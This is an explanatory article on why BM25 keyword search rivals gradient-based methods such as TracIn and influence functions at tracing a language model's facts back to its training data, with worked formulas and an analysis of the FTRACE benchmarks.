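# Why BM25 rivals gradient-based attribution on fact-tracing benchmarks

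## What is fact tracing, and how do BM25 and gradient methods score a document?

Fact tracing is the task of finding the training documents that taught a language model a particular fact. Suppose a model continues the prompt "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw". A fact-tracing method scores each training document for this answer and sorts the documents by score. If the method works, the documents that taught the model Curie's birthplace rank highest.

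*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi et al., 2022) named the task and introduced its first benchmark. The paper tested methods that compute their scores from the model's internals and compared them with BM25, a search-engine formula that counts shared words and has no access to the model. BM25 ranked the correct documents higher than those methods did. This seems odd, because BM25 would return the same ranking for any model that answered "Warsaw", including one that had never trained on those documents. The explanation depends on what the methods compute and what "correct" means in this benchmark.

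The *query* is the prompt together with its answer, here "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". A *proponent* is a training document that a benchmark labels as correct for the query, usually because it states the fact. Researchers use "document" loosely. In the benchmark of Akyürek and colleagues, it means a single sentence with a name blanked out for the model to fill in.

### Stating a fact and causing an answer

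Someone who asks where a model's answer "Warsaw" came from may want a document that says Marie Curie was born there, which is enough to check or cite the claim. They may also want a document without which the model would have answered differently. They need this second kind if they hope to remove a false claim from the model by deleting its source, or if they want to pay the writers whose work produced an answer.

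The causal version is a counterfactual test of whether the model would still output "Warsaw" for the same prompt if it were retrained without the document. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines attribution this way, as a prediction that a model trained without certain examples will no longer show the behaviour.

The documents that state a fact can differ from those that cause a model to answer with it. Curie's birthplace appears in a great many articles. If any one of them were deleted, the retrained model would almost certainly still answer "Warsaw", so by a strict one-document test none of them caused the answer, although together they surely did. Or the model may have learned the fact early in training, in which case a later article that repeats it changes very little. A model can also learn a fact from text that never states it.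 Akyürek and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii, which a model could infer from a sentence that says he was born in Honolulu.

Akyürek and colleagues write that ordinary search looks for any document that satisfies the user, whereas their benchmark is meant to test whether a method can find the examples that caused a particular model to give a particular answer. However, their labels for real-world facts come from annotations of which sentences express which facts. To bring the labels closer to causes, they concentrate on facts that the model got wrong before a second round of training (fine-tuning) on the annotated sentences and right afterwards. This is sensible because those sentences are then the most likely source. But the benchmark still uses whether a sentence states a fact as a proxy for whether it caused the answer, and BM25 is a tool for finding sentences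 that state the fact.

### The BM25 formula

BM25 (the letters stand for "best matching") comes from Okapi, a search system that ran at London's City University in the 1980s and 1990s. It treats a document as a bag of words, with no regard to their order, and adds up a score for each word $t$ of the query $q$ that appears in the document $d$:

$$\text{BM25}(d,q)=\sum_{t\in q}\;\underbrace{\log\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}}_{\text{inverse document frequency}}\;\cdot\;\frac{(k_1+1)\,f_{t,d}}{f_{t,d}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\dfrac{|d|}{\text{avg}}\right)}$$

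Here $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, $n_t$ is the number that contain the word $t$, $f_{t,d}$ is the number of times $t$ occurs in $d$, $|d|$ is the document's length in words, and "avg" is the average document length. The user chooses the constants $k_1$ and $b$. Yu and colleagues use $k_1=1.5$ and $b=0.75$, which are typical values.

The logarithm is the inverse document frequency. It gives a large weight to a word that occurs in few documents and a small weight to one that occurs in many, because finding "Curie" on a page is much better evidence that the page is relevant than finding "born". (Words in more than half of all documents would get a negative weight, so working implementations usually put a floor under it.)

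The fraction on the right accounts for term frequency, the number of times the word occurs in the document. Each additional occurrence raises the score by less than the one before. In a document of average length with $k_1=1.5$, one occurrence counts as 1, two count as 1.43, and ten count as 2.17. The value always stays below 2.5, so a page cannot reach the top of the ranking just by repeating "Warsaw".

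The denominator adjusts for document length. Long documents contain more words and would match more queries by accident, so the formula discounts them, and $b$ sets how strongly. With the settings above, a single occurrence counts as 0.69 in a document of twice the average length and as 1.29 in one of half the average length.

In an invented collection of 1,000,000 documents, 100 contain "Curie", 1,000 contain "Warsaw" and 100,000 contain "born". The example ignores "Marie", "was" and "in" for brevity. The inverse document frequencies (with natural logarithms) are about 9.2, 6.9 and 2.2. If each matching word occurs once in a document of average length, the fraction on the right equals 1 whatever the settings, so the document's score is the sum of those words' inverse document frequencies.

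| Invented document, of average length | Query words it contains | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|
| States that Curie was born in Warsaw | Curie, Warsaw, born | 18.3 |
| Describes Curie's birth without naming the city | Curie, born | 11.4 |
| Describes another person's birth in Warsaw | Warsaw, born | 9.1 |
| States that the discoverer of polonium came from the Polish capital | none | 0 |

The full statement scores highest by a wide margin, which is normal for a fact about a named person, since there are few other ways to write "Curie". The paraphrase in the last row expresses the same fact but scores the same as a page about plumbing. BM25 can also score a document too highly. "Irène Curie, born in Paris, gave a lecture in Warsaw" contains all three words and would also score 18.3 at average length, though it does not give Marie Curie's birthplace.

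Document length can also affect the score considerably. A document ten times the average length that contains each of the three words once scores only 3.6, well below the note about a stranger's birth in Warsaw. A real biography of that length would mention Curie repeatedly, and twenty mentions would raise its score to 16.4.

Akyürek and colleagues ran a variant called BM25+, which adds 1 to the term-frequency fraction. Its inventors added the 1 to keep long documents from being penalized too heavily. In the formula as Akyürek and colleagues print it, the 1 raises every document's score by the same amount, whether or not the document contains the query words, so it cannot change the ranking. They put very little effort into tuning this baseline, splitting the text at spaces and leaving all settings at their defaults.

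### Gradients and TracIn

Gradient-based attribution builds on how a model learns. During training, the model assigns a probability $p$ to the correct next token (a word or piece of one). Its *loss* $L$ is $-\log p$, which is near zero when $p$ is high and large when $p$ is low. The *gradient* of the loss, $\nabla L$, is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training lowers the loss on a document by moving the parameters a small step against the document's gradient.

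We can do the same for the query. Its loss is $-\log p(\text{Warsaw})$ after the prompt "Marie Curie was born in", and its gradient shows which parameter changes would make "Warsaw" more likely. If a training step on a document makes such a change, the document deserves some credit for the answer.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, turn this into a formula, TracIn. Write $\theta_t$ for the parameters before training step $t$ and $\eta_t$ for the step size. A step of plain gradient descent on document $d$ changes the parameters to

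$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\,\nabla L(d,\theta_t).$$

To find what this does to the query's loss, use a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight line over a small enough distance:

$$L(q,\theta_{t+1})\approx L(q,\theta_t)+\nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t).$$

Put the parameter change from the first equation into the second and rearrange:

$$L(q,\theta_t)-L(q,\theta_{t+1})\approx\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(d,\theta_t).$$

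The left side is how much the step reduced the loss on the query. The right side is the dot product of the two gradients (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results), scaled by the step size. A positive value means that learning the document made "Warsaw" more likely, and a negative value means that it made "Warsaw" less likely. Garima and colleagues call every training example with a positive score a "proponent", which has a different meaning from the benchmark label defined above.

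Adding up these values over all the steps that used the document would give its total score. Nobody stores the parameters after every step, though, so the practical version uses a handful of saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, at $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$:

$$\text{TracIn}(d,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\eta_i\,\nabla L(q,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(d,\theta_i).$$

On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues compared the predicted change in loss at each training step with the actual change and found a correlation of 0.978, so the straight-line assumption is accurate there. The other assumptions are weaker. The checkpoint formula assumes that training visits each example exactly once between checkpoints. The derivation also assumes that each step uses one document and plain gradient descent, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022)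 calls unrealistic in practice. Real training averages over batches of documents, and for large models it normally rescales the gradients before applying them. Garima and colleagues extend the formula to batches by giving each document its share of the step, and they note that other optimisers need a different formula.

### Why the length of a gradient matters

A dot product depends on the lengths of the two gradients as well as on how closely their directions match. Suppose a model has only two parameters and the query's gradient is $(2,1)$. Document A has gradient $(1,1)$, and document B, perhaps a garbled page that the model predicts very badly, has gradient $(10,-4)$. Without the step size, A scores $2+1=3$ and B scores $20-4=16$. B scores higher even though A's gradient is much closer in direction to the query's.

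Cosine normalisation divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients:

$$\cos(d,q)=\frac{\nabla L(q,\theta)\cdot\nabla L(d,\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(q,\theta)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(d,\theta)\rVert}$$

Now A scores 0.95 and B scores 0.66. Akyürek and colleagues adopt this version, drop the step sizes, and use the name TracIn for the sum of these cosines over checkpoints. Dividing by the length of the query's gradient doesn't change the ranking at a single checkpoint, because that length is the same for every document. With several checkpoints, it stops a checkpoint with large gradients from dominating the sum.

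A document with a large gradient moves the model further in a training step. Cosine similarity removes this difference in size, so the score no longer estimates the change in the query's loss. Whether this improves the ranking depends on how many of the large gradients come from garbled pages and how many from documents the model learned something from. Rescaling also doesn't help much when a gradient has shrunk almost to nothing because the model already assigns the text high probability. Later work addresses this problem by replacing the loss with the negative log-odds.

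### Influence functions

Influence functions are older than TracIn and are meant to estimate the counterfactual more directly. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the technique from robust statistics into modern machine learning. The method assumes that training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over all $n$ training documents, and estimates how those parameters would shift if one document had slightly more weight in that average.

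Give document $d$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. At the new minimum the total gradient must again be zero, and for a small shift $\Delta\theta$ this requires

$$H\,\Delta\theta+\epsilon\,\nabla L(d,\hat\theta)\approx 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\theta\approx-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(d,\hat\theta).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which records how steeply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the shift by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss per unit of extra weight:

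$$\mathcal I(d,q)=-\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(d,\hat\theta).$$

Removing a document is equivalent to changing its weight by $-1/n$, so $-\mathcal I/n$ estimates how much the query's loss would rise if we deleted the document and retrained the model. Helpful documents therefore have *negative* scores under this sign convention. Many later papers reverse the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for example, a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

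Without $H^{-1}$ and the minus sign, the formula reduces to TracIn's dot product at a single checkpoint. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data, which Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training points. In a direction where the loss curves steeply, a change would raise the loss on many documents, so one document can move the parameters only a little. In a flat direction, it can move them further. If the curvature in the two-parameter model is 4 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second, the inverse Hessian multiplies the first entries by 0.25 and the second by 4. With positive meaning helpful, document A scores $0.5+4=4.5$ and document B scores $5-16=-11$. Document B has the highest dot product but is harmful by this score, because its large entry lies in the steep direction, where the inverse Hessian shrinks it.

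The inverse Hessian does loosely what inverse document frequency does for BM25. Inverse document frequency gives little weight to words that appear in much of the collection, and the inverse Hessian gives little weight to directions shared by the gradients of many documents. The plain dot product weights all directions equally, as if a search engine gave "was" the same weight as "Curie". The analogy is limited because a direction among a model's parameters rarely corresponds to anything as distinct as a word.

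For a model with $p$ parameters, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries, and forming and inverting it takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations. The model that Akyürek and colleagues studied, mT5-base, has 580 million parameters, which is small by current standards, yet its Hessian would have about $3.4\times10^{17}$ entries and fill more than an exabyte of storage. Koh and Liang avoid forming the matrix. For each query, they approximate the vector $H^{-1}\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)$ using Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient, and then take its dot product with each document's gradient. Akyürek and colleagues judged that even this required too much computation for fact tracing, so they used TracIn.

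The theory also assumes that training has reached the exact minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, which isn't true of large neural networks. Koh and Liang found that the predicted effects of removing a training example closely matched the actual effects for a simple linear classifier on handwritten digits. This supports the formula where its assumptions hold, but is much weaker evidence that it works for a language model.

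Garima and colleagues also object that if the training data holds several near copies of a document, removing one changes almost nothing, so a perfect estimate of the removal's effect would be close to zero for every copy. This objection applies directly to facts that many documents repeat. TracIn instead divides the fall in the query's loss during training among the training documents, so all the copies can receive credit. Even gradient methods can therefore differ in how they define "the document that caused the answer".

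### What goes into each score

BM25 scores a document using the words of the query, the words of the document and some counts over the collection. The query includes the answer, so BM25 can look for pages that contain "Warsaw" along with the other query words, without inferring that Curie was born there. It doesn't use the model's parameters, the order of training, or whether the model already knew the fact, so two models with quite different histories get identical rankings if they give the same answer.

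Gradient methods also use the query, its answer and the text of each document, but they pass them all through the model. In principle, they can therefore match a query to a paraphrase that shares no words with it, and give a low score to a document that states the fact but changed nothing in the model. Using the model also makes them slow. Yu and colleagues report that computing both TracIn scores and their cosine version on one A100 graphics processor took 3.2 hours for 500 candidate documents and 28 hours for 5,000. BM25 ranked the 500 in about five seconds without a graphics processor.

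### Measuring a ranking

To compare such methods, a benchmark takes each one's ranking and looks up where the proponents landed. The two usual measures are mean reciprocal rank and recall@k. The reciprocal rank of a query is 1 divided by the rank of its first proponent, and mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over all queries. Recall@k is the share of a query's proponents that appear among the $k$ highest-ranked documents, again averaged over queries. Here are three invented queries with $k=10$:

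| Query | Ranks of its proponents | Reciprocal rank | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | 1, 4 | 1 | 2 of 2 = 1 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 2, 3, 12, 40 | 0.5 | 2 of 4 = 0.5 |
| The official language of Brazil is Portuguese | 20 | 0.05 | 0 of 1 = 0 |
| Average | | 0.52 | 0.50 |

MRR depends only on the first proponent and is very sensitive at the top of the list. Dropping from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers a query's score by 0.5, while dropping from 20 to 40 lowers it by 0.025. MRR suits a user who wants only one good source. Recall@k also gives credit for finding the other proponents, but its maximum is below 1 when a query has more than $k$ of them. With 50 proponents and $k=10$, for example, recall cannot exceed 0.2. Yu and colleagues avoid this ceiling by setting $k$ to the number of proponents. Authors often multiply these figures by 100, so an MRR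 of 0.52 appears as 52.

Both measures use the labels as ground truth. If the model learned the answer to a query about Obama and Hawaii from the Honolulu sentence, ranking that sentence first still counts as a miss unless an annotator marked it as stating the fact.

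## How far ahead was BM25 on the first fact-tracing benchmark?

On FTRACE-TREx, the benchmark that Akyürek and colleagues built from real-world facts, BM25's MRR was about 15 points above TracIn's best and about 10 above that of the best combination of methods that used the model. That combination matched BM25 on recall@10. How much these results prove depends on how the benchmark's labels and test sets were made.

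### From Wikipedia sentences to test queries

FTRACE-TREx combines two older datasets. One of them, *T-REx* (Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2018), contains 11 million matches between facts from Wikidata, a public database, and sentences in the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. Wikidata stores a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, for example "Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw".

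Akyürek and colleagues made two fill-in-the-blank examples for each fact in a sentence, one with the subject masked and one with the object masked. For a sentence about Curie's birth, "Marie Curie" would be masked in one example and "Warsaw" in the other. This gave 1,560,453 examples from roughly half a million sentences.

The queries come from LAMA, a test of factual knowledge in language models introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). LAMA contains at most 1,000 facts for each of 41 Wikidata relations, and all facts of a relation share the same handwritten template. FTRACE-TREx uses 31,479 of these queries. One example in the *Dataset Card for "FTRACE"* on Hugging Face is "Paul Ehrlich used to work in", with the answer "Frankfurt". Some templates produce odd wording, such as a query saying that the painter Karel van Mander "used to communicate in" Dutch.

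The proponents of a query are the masked examples whose sentence expresses the same fact. Each query has 83 on average, counting each masking separately. Since a user wants the right sentence regardless of which word is masked, the benchmark gives each sentence the score of its highest-scoring masking and ranks the sentences.

In the first version of the paper, posted in May 2022, Akyürek and colleagues argued that keyword matching alone can't solve this benchmark because names vary, with each subject or object appearing in 1.32 different forms on average. But an average that low means at least 68% of them must appear in only one form, so a query and its proponents will usually share the names that BM25 weights most heavily.

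### How the labels decide that a sentence states a fact

Elsahar and colleagues labeled the half million sentences automatically, without anyone reading them. They used software to find the named entities in each sentence and then applied three rules. Under the most permissive rule, a sentence that contains two entities connected by a relation in Wikidata is taken to express that relation. A stricter rule also requires words for the relation itself. The third rule treats an article's main entity as the subject of every sentence in the article.

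Crowdworkers checked 2,600 of the matches and judged 88% correct under the permissive rule, 95.7% under the stricter one and 97.8% under the main-entity rule. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* quotes only the 97.8%. But FTRACE-TREx's labels probably come from the other two rules, because the benchmark blanks out the subject and the main-entity rule doesn't record where the subject appears. The crowdworkers also judged whether the whole passage stated the fact, while the benchmark depends on whether a particular sentence does, so the error rate could be higher for sentences than for passages.

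The sample on the dataset card has this problem. The sentence traces the name "Austroasiatic" to the Latin words for "south" and "Asia", but it is labeled as expressing that South Asia is part of Asia and that South Asia's continent is Asia. For the query about van Mander's language, a sentence counted as correct calls Hessel Miedema a leading Dutch art historian and an authority on van Mander. It doesn't say what language van Mander spoke, but it contains both "Dutch" and "Karel van Mander".

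These mistakes are likely to favour BM25, because labelling a sentence when two names occur together is close to a word-matching search for those names. A method that correctly gave the Miedema sentence a low score would lose credit for it. The effect is probably too small to explain the whole gap in MRR, since most labels are right and most queries have other proponents, but it could matter a lot for particular relations. Under the permissive rule, crowdworkers accepted only 40% of the matches for "capital" and 14% of those for "shares border with".

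*TRAK* (2023), which introduced a later gradient-based method, also lists label errors as one possible reason why its removal tests disagreed with the benchmark.

### Facts the model learned during fine-tuning

mT5-base was pretrained on text that included all of Wikipedia, and therefore much of the material in the benchmark. Even so, its top three predictions included the right answer for only 24.3% of the queries. Fine-tuning on the masked examples raised accuracy to 47.42%.

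For the main comparison, Akyürek and colleagues used only queries on which the correct answer was outside the model's top three guesses before fine-tuning and was its top guess afterwards. This restriction favors gradient methods, which can't trace a fact to the fine-tuning data if the model had already learned it. BM25 would return the same list whether or not the model had learned the fact before fine-tuning.

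The first version of the paper argues that accuracy rose far too much for chance to explain, so the fine-tuning data must have caused many of the new answers. That seems right for the data as a whole, but the rise is weaker evidence that the particular sentences with the right label caused those answers. The model may have partly learned a fact in pretraining, and practice with this kind of exercise could have been enough for it to produce the answer. The final version concedes in a footnote that a correct answer may have been "close to the surface" before fine-tuning.

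### A small set of candidates for each query

TracIn took about 15 minutes per query on V100 GPUs to score roughly 500 candidates. At that rate, scoring all 1.56 million masked examples for a single query would take about a month. Compressing the gradients would have been faster, but Akyürek and colleagues decided against it because they couldn't then have told whether a bad ranking came from the method or the compression.

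Each method instead ranks a small candidate set, which contains:

- all of the query's proponents
- the 100 examples that BM25 ranks highest in the full corpus
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query
- 100 random examples from the whole corpus

BM25's top 100 results provide distractors that share many words with the query. Examples with the same answer are included because gradient and embedding methods tended to retrieve them regardless of topic.

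Akyürek and colleagues argue that any method that loses to BM25 on this set would also lose on the full corpus. To see why, write the rank of the first proponent as

$$\text{rank}(q)=1+\#\{\text{non-proponents that score above the best proponent}\}.$$

The candidate set contains every proponent but only some of the non-proponents. The highest-scoring proponent is therefore the same as in the full corpus, and at most as many non-proponents score above it. This means a method's MRR is at least as high on the candidate set as on the full corpus. Its recall@10 is too, because removing non-proponents can't push a proponent out of the top ten.

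BM25 gets almost no help from the smaller set, because its own strongest distractors are all in it. If the best proponent is among BM25's top 100, every example that outranks it is present and the rank is exact. If the proponent is further down, some of the examples above it may be missing, but a reciprocal rank that far down is close to zero anyway. For MRR, then,

$$\text{TracIn}_{\text{full}}\;\le\;\text{TracIn}_{\text{candidates}}\;<\;\text{BM25}_{\text{candidates}}\;\approx\;\text{BM25}_{\text{full}}.$$

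The experiment measured the middle inequality. The rest follows by arithmetic as long as a document's score doesn't depend on which other documents are in the set, so the argument is sound for the queries tested.

A method that beat BM25 on the candidate set might still do much worse than BM25 on the full corpus. Suppose that for some query a gradient method scores one in 10,000 unrelated examples above the best proponent. A random sample of 100 examples has about a 1% chance of containing such a distractor, so the proponent would probably rank first among the candidates. The full corpus would contain about 156 distractors, so the proponent would fall to about rank 157 and its reciprocal rank would drop from 1 to less than 0.01.

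In *FASTTRACK*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) ranked a fixed pool of 10,000 examples for 100 queries from the same benchmark, which gives some idea of what happens with more distractors. They measured F1, which is high only when both recall and precision (the share of retrieved examples that are proponents) are high. At each method's best list length, BM25 reached an F1 of 0.40 and TracIn 0.02.

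The larger pool only partly explains such a low score. Chen and colleagues drew their queries at random from the whole benchmark, not just from facts learned during fine-tuning, so the model would have known some facts beforehand and never learned others. They were also promoting a competing method and had less reason to get the most out of TracIn. Still, the result is in the direction the upper-bound argument predicts, and a pool of 10,000 is less than 1% of the masked examples.

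### The results

Akyürek and colleagues also tested a method based on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text internally. They averaged a layer's outputs over the tokens of each text, then took the cosine similarity between the query's average and the document's. This measures how similar the model's representations of the two texts are. It requires no gradients, and the formula has no term for how training changed the model.

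The table gives scores multiplied by 100 and averaged over three random samples of 200 queries, with the standard deviation across the samples. "Fine-tuning" and "pretraining" refer to the checkpoints used to compute the TracIn scores or, for embeddings, to the final model from each stage.

| Measure | TracIn | Embeddings | TracIn + embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRR, fine-tuning | 48.56 ± 4.40 | 64.29 ± 1.32 | 58.52 ± 3.83 |
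| MRR, pretraining | 62.38 ± 1.99 | 60.59 ± 1.13 | 67.66 ± 0.22 |
| Recall@10, fine-tuning | 56.02 ± 0.67 | 57.89 ± 1.38 | 61.72 ± 0.08 |
| Recall@10, pretraining | 57.54 ± 1.25 | 54.91 ± 0.32 | 61.59 ± 1.35 |

BM25 doesn't use a checkpoint, so it has a single MRR of 77.55 ± 1.50 and a single recall@10 of 60.89 ± 2.31. A crude baseline that favours every example with the same answer as the query got an MRR of 14.50 and a recall@10 of 10.32, so TracIn and the embeddings were doing more than matching answers.

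BM25's MRR is 9.89 points higher than the best ensemble's, a gap several times the spread between samples. A query whose first proponent isn't at rank 1 has a reciprocal rank of at most 0.5, so BM25 must have ranked a proponent first for at least 55% of queries. TracIn with fine-tuning checkpoints can't have done so for more than 49%, or its MRR would have been higher.

On recall, by contrast, the ensemble's 61.72 is slightly above BM25's 60.89, but the difference is well within the error bars. TracIn alone is lower, by 3.35 points with pretraining checkpoints and 4.87 with fine-tuning checkpoints. The ranges just overlap in the first case and don't in the second, though three samples are too few to estimate the spread with much confidence. The final paper states that BM25 beats the model-based methods on both measures. This is true of the averages for TracIn and embeddings separately, but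 not of the ensemble.

BM25 was better on this benchmark for a reader who wants a single page to check a claim against, but the ensemble would have worked about equally well for a reader willing to go through ten sentences.

The tie on recall depends on the small candidate set. On the full corpus, BM25's recall would be the same, while the ensemble's could only stay the same or fall. Akyürek and colleagues also searched for the best layers and settings for TracIn and the embeddings, but ran BM25 with its defaults. So the comparison probably favors the methods that use the model.

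TracIn did better with pretraining checkpoints, which is odd because they date from before the model trained on any of the benchmark's masked examples. Scores computed from them estimate what a sentence *would have* done to the model at that stage, had it been in the training data, but the queries are about facts that the model got right only after fine-tuning. Checkpoints from fine-tuning gave an MRR almost 14 points lower. Saturation may explain part of the gap, but either way, TracIn's best result here is hard to interpret as identifying the sentences that taught the model the fact.

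### What TracIn found instead

A breakdown in the first version of the paper helps explain the misses. It covers facts the model learned during pretraining, so its queries differ from those in the table above. Akyürek and colleagues computed MRR four times, counting a sentence as correct if it matched the whole fact in one case, and only the relation, subject or object in the others.

| Method | Whole fact | Relation | Subject | Object |
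|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.75 | 87.96 | 77.64 | 91.89 |
| TracIn | 53.21 | 80.66 | 54.80 | 84.54 |

TracIn was about 7 points behind BM25 at finding the right relation or object, but 23 points behind at finding the right subject. It tended to retrieve sentences of the right kind about the wrong person or thing.

For the query about van Mander's language, the three sentences that TracIn ranked highest all had "Dutch" as the missing word, but none mentioned van Mander. One was about Hungarian refugees whom Dutch households took in, another gave the Dutch name of a Romanesque church, and the third was about a writer from Suriname who wrote in Dutch.

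BM25 ranked van Mander's biography first, which the benchmark counts as wrong, followed by a sentence about art in Haarlem that mentions his book, which it counts as right.

The benchmark gives no credit for a sentence from which the model could have inferred the fact, so some of TracIn's apparent mistakes might be real causes that the labels leave out. Akyürek and colleagues looked through the errors and concluded that most were not. The retrieved passages typically had the right relation but the wrong subject and object, and offered no basis for inferring the answer. They checked the errors informally and give no count, but the breakdown by subject is consistent with their conclusion.

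### Limits of the comparison

All the results are for one model, mT5-base, which Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned to fill blanks in single sentences. This is quite different from training a model to continue long documents. They acknowledge in the final version that other architectures or training data could give substantially different results. The queries also cover only 41 relations, with one template for each.

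The comparison also leaves out influence functions that use the Hessian, because they take too much compute. If TracIn retrieves sentences about the wrong subject because exercises of the same kind produce similar gradients, the inverse Hessian might help by giving less weight to what those gradients share. The paper doesn't test this, though it mentions approximations to influence functions that need less compute as a promising direction. Its result is therefore evidence against the versions of TracIn and embedding similarity that it tested, and only indirectly against gradient-based attribution in general.

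### How the claims changed between versions

Akyürek and colleagues first titled their paper *Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They wrote in the abstract that neither gradient methods nor embeddings can trace facts reliably, and that both fail to outperform a baseline with no access to the model. The version published in the proceedings of a language-processing conference in December 2022 had "Towards" at the front of its title. In the new abstract, they wrote that "much headroom remains", with BM25's higher precision as an example, and that implementation details can significantly improve the existing methods.

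The results support the softer wording. In the first version's main table, the ensemble of TracIn and embeddings trailed BM25 by 23 points in MRR and about 9 in recall@10. In the final version, which used facts learned during fine-tuning, it trailed by about 10 points in MRR and matched BM25 in recall. The final version also added a synthetic dataset on which TracIn beat BM25. However, it understates BM25's 10-point lead in MRR by calling BM25's results "only a little better".

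In the first version, adding TracIn's scores to BM25's raised the MRR from 77.75 to 79.65, a result missing from the final version's main table. The gain is about as large as the spread between samples, so it is weak evidence that the gradients contain useful information that the words don't.

TracIn's score changed much more than BM25's between the paper's two versions. With fine-tuning checkpoints, on facts learned during fine-tuning, TracIn's MRR was 29.49 in the first version and 48.56 in the final one. The earlier run didn't rescale the gradients to match the optimiser, but according to the final version, rescaling adds only about 4 points. BM25 scored 77.75 in one version's main table and 77.55 in the other's, even though the queries changed.

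## When does BM25 lose?

The obvious explanation for BM25's lead on FTRACE-TREx is that queries and their proponents share names. If so, BM25 should lose when the names differ. It does lose on two benchmarks designed to reduce shared wording, but those benchmarks differ from FTRACE-TREx in other ways that favour methods that use the model.

### Shared names in FTRACE-TREx

FTRACE-TREx queries and encyclopedia sentences usually write a name the same way, and BM25 is also given the answer to search for. For the query "Kenneth Leighton plays", with the answer "piano", it can look for sentences that contain "Kenneth", "Leighton" and "piano". Its top three results are masked versions of the same sentence, which says that the composer Kenneth Leighton wrote a prize-winning piece for piano. The benchmark counts this sentence as correct, although the sentence doesn't say he played the instrument.

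TracIn's top three for the same query are about a man who attended Leighton Park School, a priest called Kenneth Augustine Bray, and a church on Leighton Road. The embedding method ranks an artist and a film actress with the surname Leighton first and second, and the composer third. These methods also seem to have matched words, but only part of the name.

The best layer for TracIn points the same way. Akyürek and colleagues computed its scores from different parts of the model and got the best ranking from the embedding layer, a table with one vector for each token. A text's loss gradient is zero for the vector of any token that the text doesn't contain. The dot product of two gradients on this layer is therefore

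$$\nabla_E L(q)\cdot\nabla_E L(d)=\sum_{w\,\in\,q\,\cap\,d} g_w(q)\cdot g_w(d),$$

where $E$ is the table and $g_w$ is the gradient for the vector of token $w$. (This holds for a model like mT5, which uses a separate table to produce its output.) Like BM25, the formula is a sum over what the query and the document share. The weights are different, because they come from the model and depend on context, and the shared units can be pieces of words.

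The embedding method also did best with the output of this first layer, where a token's vector doesn't yet depend on the words around it. Akyürek and colleagues infer that much of the method's success comes from lexical similarity, meaning shared or similar words. So shared wording probably helps all three methods on FTRACE-TREx, and BM25 makes the best use of it.

### Invented entities with four names each

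Akyürek and colleagues built a second dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, to test the methods with less shared wording. It has 5,000 invented entities, each written in four ways, such as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" and "entity-IV" for the fourth. The facts connect random pairs of entities through 37 relations from the real dataset, each with an added paraphrase, such as "birth place is" for "was born in".

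The training set contains 50,000 such facts, two per example, in 3.19 million masked examples. One query is "entity-3300 was written in", with the answer "entity-CMXCVII". In a training example with this fact, the first entity may appear as "MMMCCC-entity" and the second as "997-entity". BM25 splits text at spaces, so it treats these four names as unrelated words.

mT5 answered none of the queries correctly before fine-tuning and 81% afterwards. The table gives results for facts it learned during fine-tuning, averaged over two samples of 200 queries. Precision@10 is the precision of the ten highest-ranked sentences, and recall@10 is low for every method because a query has far more than ten proponents.

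| Method | MRR | Precision@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the query | 36.47 | 30.43 | 2.45 |
| BM25 | 87.69 | 52.02 | 4.20 |
| Embeddings | 99.58 | 97.12 | 7.83 |
| TracIn | 100.00 | 99.50 | 8.02 |

TracIn ranked a proponent first for every query, and almost all of its top ten were proponents. BM25 usually ranked a proponent at or near the top, but only about half of its top ten were proponents.

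The four surface forms could produce roughly this result. If each mention of an entity uses one of the forms at random, a proponent has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the query on both names. A query has 62 proponents on average, so about four would match on both. BM25 can rank those four highly, but after that it has to rank sentences that share only one name with the query, and many of those state other facts about the same entity.

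However, this result depends heavily on splitting the text at spaces. If BM25 also split at hyphens, "entity-4" and "4-entity" would both contain the word "4", and each entity would have two forms rather than four. The chance of matching both names would rise to 1 in 4, so about 15 of the 62 proponents would match both, enough to fill the top ten. A one-line change to BM25's settings might therefore remove much of its loss. Paraphrases such as "entity-3193's birth place" cause a similar problem, because splitting at spaces makes "entity-3193's" a different word from "entity-3193".

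The forms also differ from each other much more than the forms of a real name usually do. Many variants of a real name share a word, as "Barack Obama" and "Obama" do. Roman and Arabic numerals are closer to the rarer case of a pen name that shares no word with the real name.

TracIn found some matches of this kind. For one query about "entity-2686", its top result was a proponent with the number written as MMDCLXXXVI, while BM25's top result repeated both of the query's names exactly. But the embeddings scored less than half a point below TracIn in MRR and about two points below it in precision. So BM25's loss here is evidence for using the model in some way, but only weak evidence for using its gradients.

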